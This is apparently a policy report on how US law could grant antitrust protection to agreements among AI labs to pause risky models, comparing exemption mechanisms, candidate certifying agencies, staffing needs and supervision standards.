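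The September reports differ about how far the amendment got. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, although its headline describes only an attempt. The Congressional Record entry shows that the amendment was submitted and "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later, but records no vote. An informal deal between negotiators would explain both accounts, but it would not have made the exemption part of the bill.

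By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, and the Senate's version was the one from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders of the two chambers then worked on a final text, which they had not released by December 4. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) names three measures on chip exports that the leaders had agreed to include. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) also covers chips in its account of the talks and mentions no antitrust exemption.

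In early December 2026, the exemption was not law, and there was no public sign that it was in the final defense bill. Negotiators may not have dropped it, because these texts can change until the last day. Banks lost a provision at this stage in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove his measure giving American companies first access to AI chips.

If the final text omits the exemption, the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. They want stronger rules for AI companies, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord that he and six technology executives signed in September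 relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits.

### A 60-day pause under every mechanism

Suppose three labs discover that their newest models can break into company networks without human help. On June 1 they agree not to release any model that scores above a set level on a common hacking test for 60 days, until July 31. They will use the time to warn software makers and fix the worst flaws.

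The table shows each mechanism as if AI developers could use it, though most are limited to one industry or country. Day counts start at the labs' first filing, or at the first official step if officials have to begin the process.

| Mechanism | What the labs file | Who decides | Days to protection | If the agency is silent | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act alone | Nothing | A court, afterwards | Never | No agency involved | Prosecution, injunction, treble damages |
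| Shipping Act of 1916 | The agreement | The shipping regulator | No limit | No protection | Anything outside the approval |
| Shipping Act of 1984 | The agreement and market data | Nobody, unless the regulator sues | 45, or about 100 after a data request | Immunity | Injunction; anything outside the filed text |
| Business review letter | Full documents | Justice Department | Target of 60–90 at best; over a year on average in the past | No assurance | Private and state suits; a change of policy |
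| FTC advisory opinion | Full description | Commissioners or staff | Usually several months | No assurance | Private and state suits; a change of policy |
| EU notification, to 2004 | Official form | European Commission | None for fines; often no formal exemption at all | Shield from fines continues | Agreement may be void |
| European guidance letters | Description of the plan | One competition authority | 356 in the WWF-UK case | No assurance | Courts and other authorities |
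| Australian authorisation | Public application | ACCC | About 200, longer if extended | Immunity after six months | Appeal; a broken condition |
| Australian interim approval | Application | ACCC | 1 or 2 in the fuel cases | No protection | Withdrawal at any time |
| Australian emergency law, 2026 | Application, or nothing under a class exemption | Treasurer or government declares, ACCC approves | No fixed period | No protection | Revocation; end of the declaration |
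| Airline immunity | Agreement, on a public docket | Transportation Department | About 360 for Star, 624 for Delta | No protection | Excluded routes; withdrawal |
| Export certificate | Application | Commerce, with Justice's consent | 90 | Justice's silence is consent; Commerce's is not | Single damages; a rare suit by the Attorney General |
| Research-venture notice | Short notice after signing | Nobody | 30 at most | Single damages | The whole pause, which the law excludes |
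| Section 708 agreement | Nothing; officials begin | Sponsoring official and Attorney General | At least 10 before the first meeting; months in practice | No protection | A defense to prove; anything outside the plan |
| Cybersecurity act of 2015 | Nothing | A court, afterwards | None for threat data | No agency involved | The whole pause |
| AI bill of 2026 | Secret notice | Nobody beforehand | None after the notice | Exemption, if the labs can prove it | Treble damages if they cannot; injunction |
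| Amendment 6561 | Secret notice | Nobody beforehand | None after the notice | Exemption, if the labs can prove it | As for the bill, and perhaps the pause itself |

The table leaves out Webb-Pomerene registration, Australian notification and the EU's block exemptions, because none of them would protect this pause.

The pause is too short for most of the other mechanisms. An export certificate issued on time would arrive on August 30, a month after the labs had released their models. A business review letter issued on the earliest target date would arrive on July 31, as the pause ended. A shipping-style filing would take effect on July 16, but one request for more data would delay it until after the pause. Among the mechanisms that let an official refuse protection before it begins, only Australia's interim approval has regularly been fast enough.

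While the labs waited, each could hold back its own model, as long as it decided alone. But each would know that a rival might release first and take its customers, and the agreement is meant to remove that fear.

The bill lets labs act quickly because they need no government decision first, but its protection is less certain than immunity. Suppose business customers could prove that the delay from a pause cost them $200 million, though that would be hard for a product they had never used. Treble damages would be $600 million, and one lab might have to pay it all. If its lawyers saw a 50 percent chance that a court would find the pause illegal, the lab's expected cost without any exemption would be $300 million. The table below also assumes an 85 percent chance that the lab could prove its purpose under the bill.

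| Legal rule | Expected cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| Treble damages, no exemption | $300 million |
| Single damages, no exemption | $100 million |
| The bill's exemption, treble damages if it fails | $45 million |
| The bill's exemption, single damages if it fails | $15 million |

The bill removes most of the risk on these invented figures, but $45 million may still be more than a 60-day pause is worth to one company. Congress could cut the $45 million by two-thirds by making companies that gave notice liable only for single damages. That change would also make a dishonest pause cheaper, so it would be easier to defend if an official had looked at the notice first.

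None of the American mechanisms would protect the labs abroad. If they held back their models worldwide, they would have to judge for themselves whether the pause met the EU's four conditions, and they could be fined heavily if they were wrong. EU regulators might not be sympathetic, since the EU's antitrust chief argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Perlman 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

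## Which agency should certify AI safety agreements, and with whose consent

Under the July 2026 bill, no official would have to judge a joint pause before it began. If Congress wants an official to check first, that official will have to decide whether the agreement reduces a serious risk and whether it restrains competition more than necessary, which are very different questions.

### Two questions for one certificate

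Engineers and security specialists should answer the safety question. They have to know what a model can do, how soon other developers will match it, and how long defenders need to prepare. They also have to compare the agreement with what the companies would do without it. The agreement adds nothing if every lab would hold back its model anyway, and very little if a foreign developer will release an equally capable model in two weeks.

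Assessing an agreement's effect on competition requires people who know how firms collude. They would ask which customers the agreement harms, whether a company outside it could serve those customers, and what the members will learn about one another's plans.

Technical and competition staff need to work together, because judging whether a restraint goes further than necessary requires knowing what is necessary. Suppose three labs ask to hold back five new products for 60 days. Technical staff find that only two of the products can break into company networks, and that software makers could fix the worst flaws in 40 days. Competition staff notice that the labs also plan to exchange release dates for all of next year. A good certificate would allow a 40-day delay of the two products but no exchange of later release dates. A technical agency working alone might have overlooked the exchange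 of dates, and a competition agency would have had no basis for cutting the delay from 60 days to 40.

Someone must then weigh the safety gain against the harm that remains. One antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought such balancing "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Congress can do part of this balancing in advance, as it did for exports, by listing the risks that justify an agreement and letting officials decide whether a particular plan fits.

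### The Antitrust Division and the FTC

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has the strongest legal position of any candidate. It can prosecute cartels, the Commerce Department needs its consent to issue export certificates, and Section 708 agreements need a finding from the Attorney General. It also routinely handles confidential business files. But it knows little about AI models, and its independence is in doubt.

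Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that lobbyists pressed Gail Slater, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, to drop a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, and appealed to officials above her team. The administration ousted her after less than a year, and the department settled the case. A group of states continued the suit, and in April 2026 a jury found that Live Nation had broken antimonopoly laws. The states could continue only because no federal official had given Live Nation immunity. The account of the lobbying comes from one outlet, but AI companies, whose chief executives met President Trump at the White House in September, could apply the same pressure.

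For most of its history the FTC was more independent. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). When President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, she sued and won in the trial court, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

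On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that the Court held that the limit violates the separation of powers and overruled the 1935 decision. According to FBT Gibbons' *In Trump v. Slaughter, Supreme Court Issues Landmark Opinion*, Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove officers who exercise executive power. The National Law Review notes one remaining exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An agency that grants or refuses antitrust immunity would hardly qualify. In a separate case, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, but an AI regulator would resemble the FTC much more than a central bank.

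The FTC still knows as much about competition as the Antitrust Division does. Its commissioners can also publish dissents, which the public may find useful when an agency grants immunity, but a president can now dismiss commissioners who dissent.

### The Commerce Department and CAISI

The Commerce Department is the best qualified agency on technical grounds. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Commerce has also issued export certificates with the Justice Department since the 1980s, so its lawyers have experience defining precisely which conduct is protected.

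CAISI's legal footing is weak because Congress has never formally authorized it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A Commerce Secretary could therefore reorganize it or change its task. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. CAISI also sees models only because their developers allow it, which would make it awkward to refuse those developers a certificate.

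Commerce has other powers over the same companies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public access, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A lab that had just faced such controls might agree to a pause because Commerce wanted one, and Commerce would then certify an agreement it had in effect ordered.

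The Commerce Department's job is to promote American business. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure in the case that prompted much of the criticism. Nobody has established wrongdoing, but a pause in AI training would directly affect demand for Nvidia's chips, so a certifying officer would need to be subject to strict rules on holdings.

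### Security agencies

Security agencies can judge some risks better than other agencies can. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lau and colleagues explain that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the classified tests that determine which models qualify for this access. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

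The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it is the natural agency to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The House draft of June 2026 would have directed the department to set up test sites for AI systems together with two science agencies.

None of these bodies has much experience with competition issues. They also work in secret, so the customers harmed by a pause might never learn the agencies' reasons for approving it. Some have a stake in the outcome. For example, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which wants the most capable models for its own use.

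CISA may be more useful for hosting exchanges between companies than for certifying their agreements. Companies already exchange threat data under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that law was due to lapse on December 11, 2026. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep a House provision that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

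### A new regulator or the White House

Several Democrats want a new agency. Its staff could combine both kinds of knowledge from the start, but it would take years to build, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress could not protect its leaders from dismissal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the National AI Charter Authority that Representative Jayapal proposes. The council would partly compensate for the lack of protection, because the president cannot remove state attorneys general. They are also among the plaintiffs whose suits a grant of immunity would block. The authority would be funded by charter fees from the companies it oversees, which would free it from annual budget fights but make it dependent on the industry.

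The White House already has its own body, the "Super Intelligence Force," which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The other members he named are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the government's personnel chief and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Republic World, *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

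The force can coordinate agencies, but only Congress can give anyone the power to bar antitrust suits. The force would also be an unlikely choice to judge pauses. Clayton has no background in the tech industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), and he said in September that no American should think a pause "a good strategy" (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump named nobody from the Antitrust Division or CAISI to the force.

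| Candidate | Powers it has now | Competition knowledge | Technical knowledge | Secrets | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | Prosecutes; consents to export certificates | High | Low | Business files | Political pressure over its cases |
| FTC | Civil suits, advisory opinions | High | Low | Business files | Dismissal of commissioners at will |
| Commerce, with CAISI | Export certificates and export controls | Some | High | Business files, and models that labs choose to share | Promotes the industry; reliance on labs |
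| NSA, CISA, Energy | Testing, without power to license | Very low | High on cyber and weapons | Classified | Interest in using the models |
| New regulator | None until Congress acts | Depends on hiring | Depends on hiring | Depends on the law | Dismissal at will; possibly fees |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination only | Through the FTC chairman | Low | Classified | Direct White House control |

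### What the bills would give each agency

Most of the bills would let an agency restrain individual developers but would not address agreements between developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many of these bills.

| Proposal | Lead agency | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | License outside verifiers; suspend a model |
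| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order a shutdown when AI causes certain catastrophes |
| SAFE AI Act | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Lead the testing and verification of models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Protect the public from AI risks; advanced development pauses until it exists |
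| National AI Charter Act | A new authority, and Congress for the largest firms | Approve or refuse companies |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Justice Department | Receive notice of an agreement; seek an injunction |

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, spells out its roles in the most detail. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The drafters first put oversight in CAISI, but the bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary can appoint alone. Section 708, by contrast, gives the same kind of responsibility only to the president or a Senate-confirmed official.

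The Under Secretary would license independent verification organizations, which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to retain one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in would collect penalties for breaches of the reporting and verification rules. The federal courts in Washington would review the Secretary's orders.

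The summary lists no antitrust provision, which may be partly because of committee boundaries. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the drafters split their original 269-page text so that each part went to the committee with jurisdiction, and that the FRONTIER Act is before Energy and Commerce. The Judiciary Committees handle antitrust.

Even so, the bill would change what a certifier has to do. If three labs had dangerous models, the Secretary could send each a 45-day order, and the labs would stop at the same time without an agreement. But the Secretary could issue an order only if there were a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Pacing agreements are meant to take effect earlier, when the labs expect trouble but cannot show that it is imminent.

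The bill also makes its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab might later argue that this rule voids a condition in a certificate, such as a promise not to release a model until it passes a test. The lab would probably lose because it accepted the condition voluntarily, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

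The text is likely to change. Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to go to court before suspending a model and would bar all other federal agencies from suspending one (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of October 2026, comes closer to addressing agreements. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure owners to write voluntary standards. Rivals would meet regularly under a technical agency that has no responsibility for competition.

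### Four ways to join two agencies

American law has three ways to combine a lead agency with a competition agency, and a fourth in which one agency acts alone and leaves the remaining steps to a court. In the table's hypothetical example, three labs agree on June 1 to a 60-day pause, and the lead agency favors it.

| Arrangement | Where it exists | The competition agency objects | The competition agency does not answer |
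|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrence | Export certificates | No protection | Consent, but only on day 80, after the pause |
| Comment | Airlines | The lead agency may still protect the pause | The lead agency may decide without it |
| Required finding | Section 708 | No protection | No protection |
| Filing, then a court | Ocean carriers | Protection, unless a judge stops the pause | Protection after 45 days |

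An objection has more effect under concurrence than the table shows, because Commerce has reason to remove from its draft anything Justice will not accept. Under the airline system, Justice has to persuade the Department of Transportation, and in the Star Alliance case it won only exclusions for some routes.

Another problem with using the shipping model for AI is that its test covers only competition. An agency that thought a pause would not improve safety, but would not harm customers either, would have no ground to object. The agreement would have immunity without benefiting the public.

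A second agency also makes mistakes. Suppose both agencies check whether a pause is longer than the risk requires, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of good plans and wrongly accepts 30 percent of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve raises the share of good plans rejected from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and cuts the share of bad plans accepted from 30 percent to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). This is worthwhile if certifying a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

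The agencies' mistakes will not be fully independent, however. Both would rely on facts from the same labs, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* both would answer to the same president. Concurrence still brings in a second kind of expertise, but if the White House wanted a plan approved, the second agency's consent might not add an independent political judgment.

### Who should lead

Competition officials are better than technical officials at questioning applicants' claims. Applicants have every reason to describe an agreement not to compete as a safety measure, and antitrust lawyers have long experience with such descriptions. An antitrust agency can ask CAISI for a written finding on the risk, whereas a technical agency would find it harder to acquire the lawyers' skepticism. The harm from a wrong approval also falls within the competition officials' field, because customers lose both a product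 and the right to sue over it. However, every agreement to pause development limits output, so a competition agency that applied its ordinary test would refuse almost all of them. Under any other test it would be ruling on safety, which the Justice Department does not want to do.

A technical agency leading certification would start with the danger the agreement is meant to address. It could judge within days whether a new model was as dangerous as the labs claimed, perhaps because it had already tested the model. The export certification program is a working precedent that costs little to run, but the few companies that would apply for AI certificates have far more influence in Washington than the fruit and almond growers in the export program.

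Others would have no certifier. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, and one preferred direct regulation of developers because it would not depend on the companies' incentives. Another suggested leaving the work to a standard-setting organization. KUNR reports that David Sacks, an adviser who backs the idea of a slowdown, told the labs on social media to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A public order has advantages over a private agreement because it binds companies that refuse to join and an elected government is accountable for it.

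This last argument would be the strongest if the government could issue such orders, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law allowing it to. A lab that pauses alone also has no assurance that its rivals will pause too. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, certificates will be needed mainly for joint precautions against risks that are serious but not yet imminent.

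Commerce should certify AI safety agreements, based on a written safety finding from CAISI or a security agency, and only with the consent of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Both departments should receive the application on the first day, because the export program's timetable is too slow for a 60-day pause. The Division's silence can count as consent when labs want to share test results, because a mistake there would do little harm. A limit on training or release should require signed consent, even though a slow department could then block a good plan by doing nothing.

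Congress could also let state attorneys general keep the power to sue to stop a certified pause, though not for damages. Developers would lose some certainty, but they would still be safe from treble damages. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, and states sometimes continue a case after the Justice Department stops, as they did in the Live Nation case.

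## The staff and technical knowledge a reviewer would need

Officials who certify an agreement between AI developers to pause have to understand both the models and the market. The Antitrust Division has hundreds of lawyers and one engineer. CAISI has technical staff, but its budget is about $10 million a year and it has had no permanent director since July 2026. By a rough estimate, five or six full-time reviewers could handle an ordinary year of applications, but an emergency would require about four times as many reviewers within days.

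### What reviewers must judge

| Question | Skills needed |
|---|---|
| Is the hazard real? | Model testing; knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons |
| Can the labs measure the threshold that triggers a pause? | Statistics and test design |
| Is the delay longer than the tests and repairs need? | Experience of running tests and fixing software flaws |
| Does the agreement harm rivals outside it? | Antitrust economics and law |
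| Does the shared information reveal commercial plans? | Antitrust law; knowledge of how labs train models |

A model's test results depend heavily on how the testers set it up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that evaluators must experiment with the tools around a model to find out what it can do at its best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or just tried every possibility. A reviewer who reads only the labs' own summary can't tell whether the labs have overstated the danger to justify a convenient delay.

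Chance can push a model's test score above or below a threshold. Suppose labs agree to pause once a model solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. A model that would solve 45 percent of such tasks in the long run has about an 18 percent chance of solving at least 50 of these and triggering a pause. With 400 tasks, the chance of solving at least half falls to about 2.5 percent. A lab that wanted to avoid a pause could also run the test several times and report the lowest score.

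In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The result depends on the text, so reviewers would have to make every lab use the same text and keep it out of the training data. Perplexity also doesn't show directly whether a model can break into a network. OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

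Lawyers will notice if labs exchange prices or release dates, but they may overlook technical data from which rivals could infer the same plans. If a lab tells its rivals that a training run needs 10²⁷ computing operations and that its chips perform 10²⁰ a second, they can work out that the run will take about 116 days. They could also tell from perplexity scores who is ahead, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own scores were competitively sensitive when it published them. The labs may need some of this data to check that everyone is keeping the agreement, so an engineer and a lawyer would have to decide together how much detail is enough.

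Antitrust economists already assess whether mergers would harm outsiders, and they could also assess whether an agreement between labs would harm small companies that build products on the labs' models.

### Current staff and budgets

| Body | Budget, fiscal 2026 | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | $245.0 million | 1 engineer, 5 statisticians |
| FTC | $383.6 million | Perhaps two dozen technologists, on an old plan |
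| CAISI | About $10 million | At most about 28 specialists at IFP's cost per person |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Several times as many as CAISI could afford |

The Antitrust Division has 776 positions, 434 of them for attorneys, according to the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. The department's detailed tables also list 149 paralegals and 43 posts in the group that includes economists. They have no category for computer scientists, and the number of statisticians has fallen from nine to five in a year. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* cites an estimate that the Division has lost at least 86 attorneys and economists since President Trump's second term began.

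The Antitrust Division told Congress in the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* that its work had stretched its staff and technology "to their limits". It often needs several weeks to process a company's documents before its lawyers can read them. The government's wider use of the Defense Production Act has also given it more agreements to monitor. The Division argued that a unit of data scientists and engineers, which many other competition agencies have, would make it more effective, but it requested no new positions and slightly less money than the year before.

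The FTC requested $426.7 million and 1,183 staff years, 600 of them for competition, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The agency has an Office of Technology, and when the office opened, the FTC planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. Those technologists work on consumer protection as well as competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson explained the budget request in June by citing expensive lawsuits and the need for economists, lawyers and paralegals (MLex, 2026).

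CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about one-eighth as much funding as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of total government spending. It also estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 specialists, and fewer once the center has bought computing power.

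The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million to do a minimal version of the work the administration has already assigned it and $84 million to do all of it. Certifying agreements would add to that work. According to FedScoop, Representative Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million when the House Science Committee considered a bill on CAISI in June, but he withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what the center would need.

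Even with more money, CAISI would need stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't assess the quality of its recent tests. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

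### What CAISI's testing agreements let it see

CAISI tests the leading American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, the government announced that it would have access to major new models before and after their public release, and would do joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks.

That access would help CAISI check a claim that a finished model can hack into networks. It would help much less with a limit on training, because the model may be half trained or not exist yet. Testing a model also doesn't show when its developer had planned to release it, how long the remaining safety work will take, or what the developer has promised its rivals. Reviewers would need the companies' internal documents to learn these things.

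Congress could require applicants to give reviewers the models and documents they ask for, so that reviews would not depend on voluntary access.

### An estimate of the workload

No agency has reviewed agreements of this kind, so the figures below are deliberately high assumptions. The assumed 24 applications are close to the 26 non-merger applications that Australia's competition agency assessed in a year for the whole Australian economy.

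| Type of agreement | Number a year | Technical weeks each | Legal and economic weeks each | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests or shared incident reports | 15 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Common capability thresholds | 6 | 8 | 6 | 84 |
| Delays or limits on training or release | 3 | 20 | 12 | 96 |
| All | 24 | | | 240 |

If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, 240 weeks of work would occupy about 5.5 people. At $350,000 each, they would cost $1.9 million. If reviews took twice as long as assumed, the cost would still be under $4 million.

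An incident would require more staff at once. Suppose three labs discover a dangerous ability in their models and need approval within two weeks for a pause and three agreements to share reports and tests. Reviewing the pause would take 32 person-weeks and reviewing the other agreements would take 12 in total, so the government would need 22 people working full time for those two weeks. Thirteen would be technical specialists, almost half of all the people CAISI could afford. The White House would probably want the same specialists to assess the danger. Adding people would speed up the review only to a point, because some tests can't begin until others finish.

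The government could reduce the work by reviewing fewer agreements in full. In the table's filing system, reviewers spend half a week screening each agreement, then fully review every delay agreement and two of the six threshold agreements. In the table's last row, a class exemption covers joint tests and shared reports, and officials approve everything else individually.

| Design | Weeks a year | Full-time reviewers | Reviewers needed in the incident |
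|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every agreement | 240 | 5.5 | 22 |
| Filing with selective review | 136 | 3.1 | 17 |
| Class exemption, with approval for the rest | 180 | 4.1 | 16 |

Selective review cuts the yearly work by 43 percent but the emergency staff by only about a quarter, because the pause accounts for most of the emergency work. Staffing needs differ more between the designs if immunity attracts harmless agreements, as exemption did in Europe in the 1960s. With 60 agreements on tests and reports instead of 15, full approval would need 9.5 reviewers, filing would need 3.6, and the class exemption would still need 4.1.

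A reviewer who spends half a week on a joint-testing agreement may miss a clause that bars members from releasing a model until the tests are over. Under a class exemption nobody reads the agreement, so the exemption would have to exclude every promise about the timing of training or release. With that exclusion, a class exemption is the best choice for agreements on testing and incident reporting, because it would free scarce technical staff to review agreements to delay training or release.

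### Where the reviewers could come from

IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and from outside government, though it considers this a stopgap. Borrowing would suit a certifier that needs 5 people in most weeks and 22 in a few. But in an incident, the lending agency will want its cyber experts too. Commerce would need a list of named people it could call on, and a written promise from each lender to release them when asked.

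**Outside evaluators.** METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and similar groups have skills that the agencies lack. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that AI companies promised in their September accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee is due to meet by January 31, 2027. The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that evaluators already inside the labs could check a pledge on the use of computing power without a new agency.

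Evaluators working inside a lab would know its systems well, but they would be poor judges of an agreement if the lab had hired them and could replace them. An evaluator who worked inside several labs would also know all their plans and could accidentally pass information from one to another. It would be safer for the government to choose the evaluator, charge the applicants for the work, and make the decision itself. The evaluator would report on the hazard and how long the tests would take, but would not see how the Antitrust Division assessed the market.

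Funding a permanent team of 22 through fees would take $7.7 million a year, or about $320,000 for each of the 24 agreements. Companies already pay $275,000 to have the government review a $1 billion merger. Large labs could easily afford such a fee, though small developers would need a discount. But the agency would collect fees only when somebody applies, and it needs the staff before then. Congress must also let the agency spend the money. In fiscal 2025 the Antitrust Division's share of merger fees exceeded its appropriation by $49.2 million, and it could not use the excess without new legislation.

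**Security clearances.** Evidence that a model can help build a weapon may be classified, and getting a clearance usually takes months, so reviewers need clearances before an incident occurs. A few lawyers and economists at the Antitrust Division need them too, because they would otherwise have to consent to a safety finding they could not read.

America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer even to median staff. CAISI's parent institute can pay some senior researchers more than the ordinary scale allows, but it can't match the labs. A law establishing CAISI might help it recruit by making its jobs look more secure. The House Science Committee approved a bill to establish it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*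 (2026).

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that would apply for approval. They may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. Agencies normally handle these conflicts of interest by making officials sell their shares and keeping them off cases that involve a former employer.

That rule works for mergers because there are thousands of companies. If there were six leading labs and each application came from three of them, a reviewer who had worked at one lab would have to step aside from half of all possible applications, and one who had worked at two, from 80 percent. Commerce could recruit from universities and the Energy Department's laboratories instead, but few people there have trained a frontier model.

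## Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal for approved AI safety agreements

Even well-qualified reviewers can approve a sound agreement and later find that the companies are using it for something else. The U.S. Supreme Court has dealt with this problem in cases where states let private businesses restrain trade. Those cases concern state regulation and do not bind Congress, which can exempt an agreement without requiring any supervision, but they provide a useful standard for how closely officials should supervise companies that receive antitrust immunity. Congress set a similar requirement in Section 708, which protects companies only if officials "actively supervised" their agreement.

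### A power to object is not supervision

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court invalidated a California law that forbade wine merchants to sell below the prices producers set. It held that a state can shield private price-fixing from federal antitrust law only if it clearly states a policy of doing so and actively supervises the result. California enforced the producers' prices but did not review whether they were reasonable or monitor the market, so the Court found the state's involvement too slight to protect what was essentially a private arrangement.

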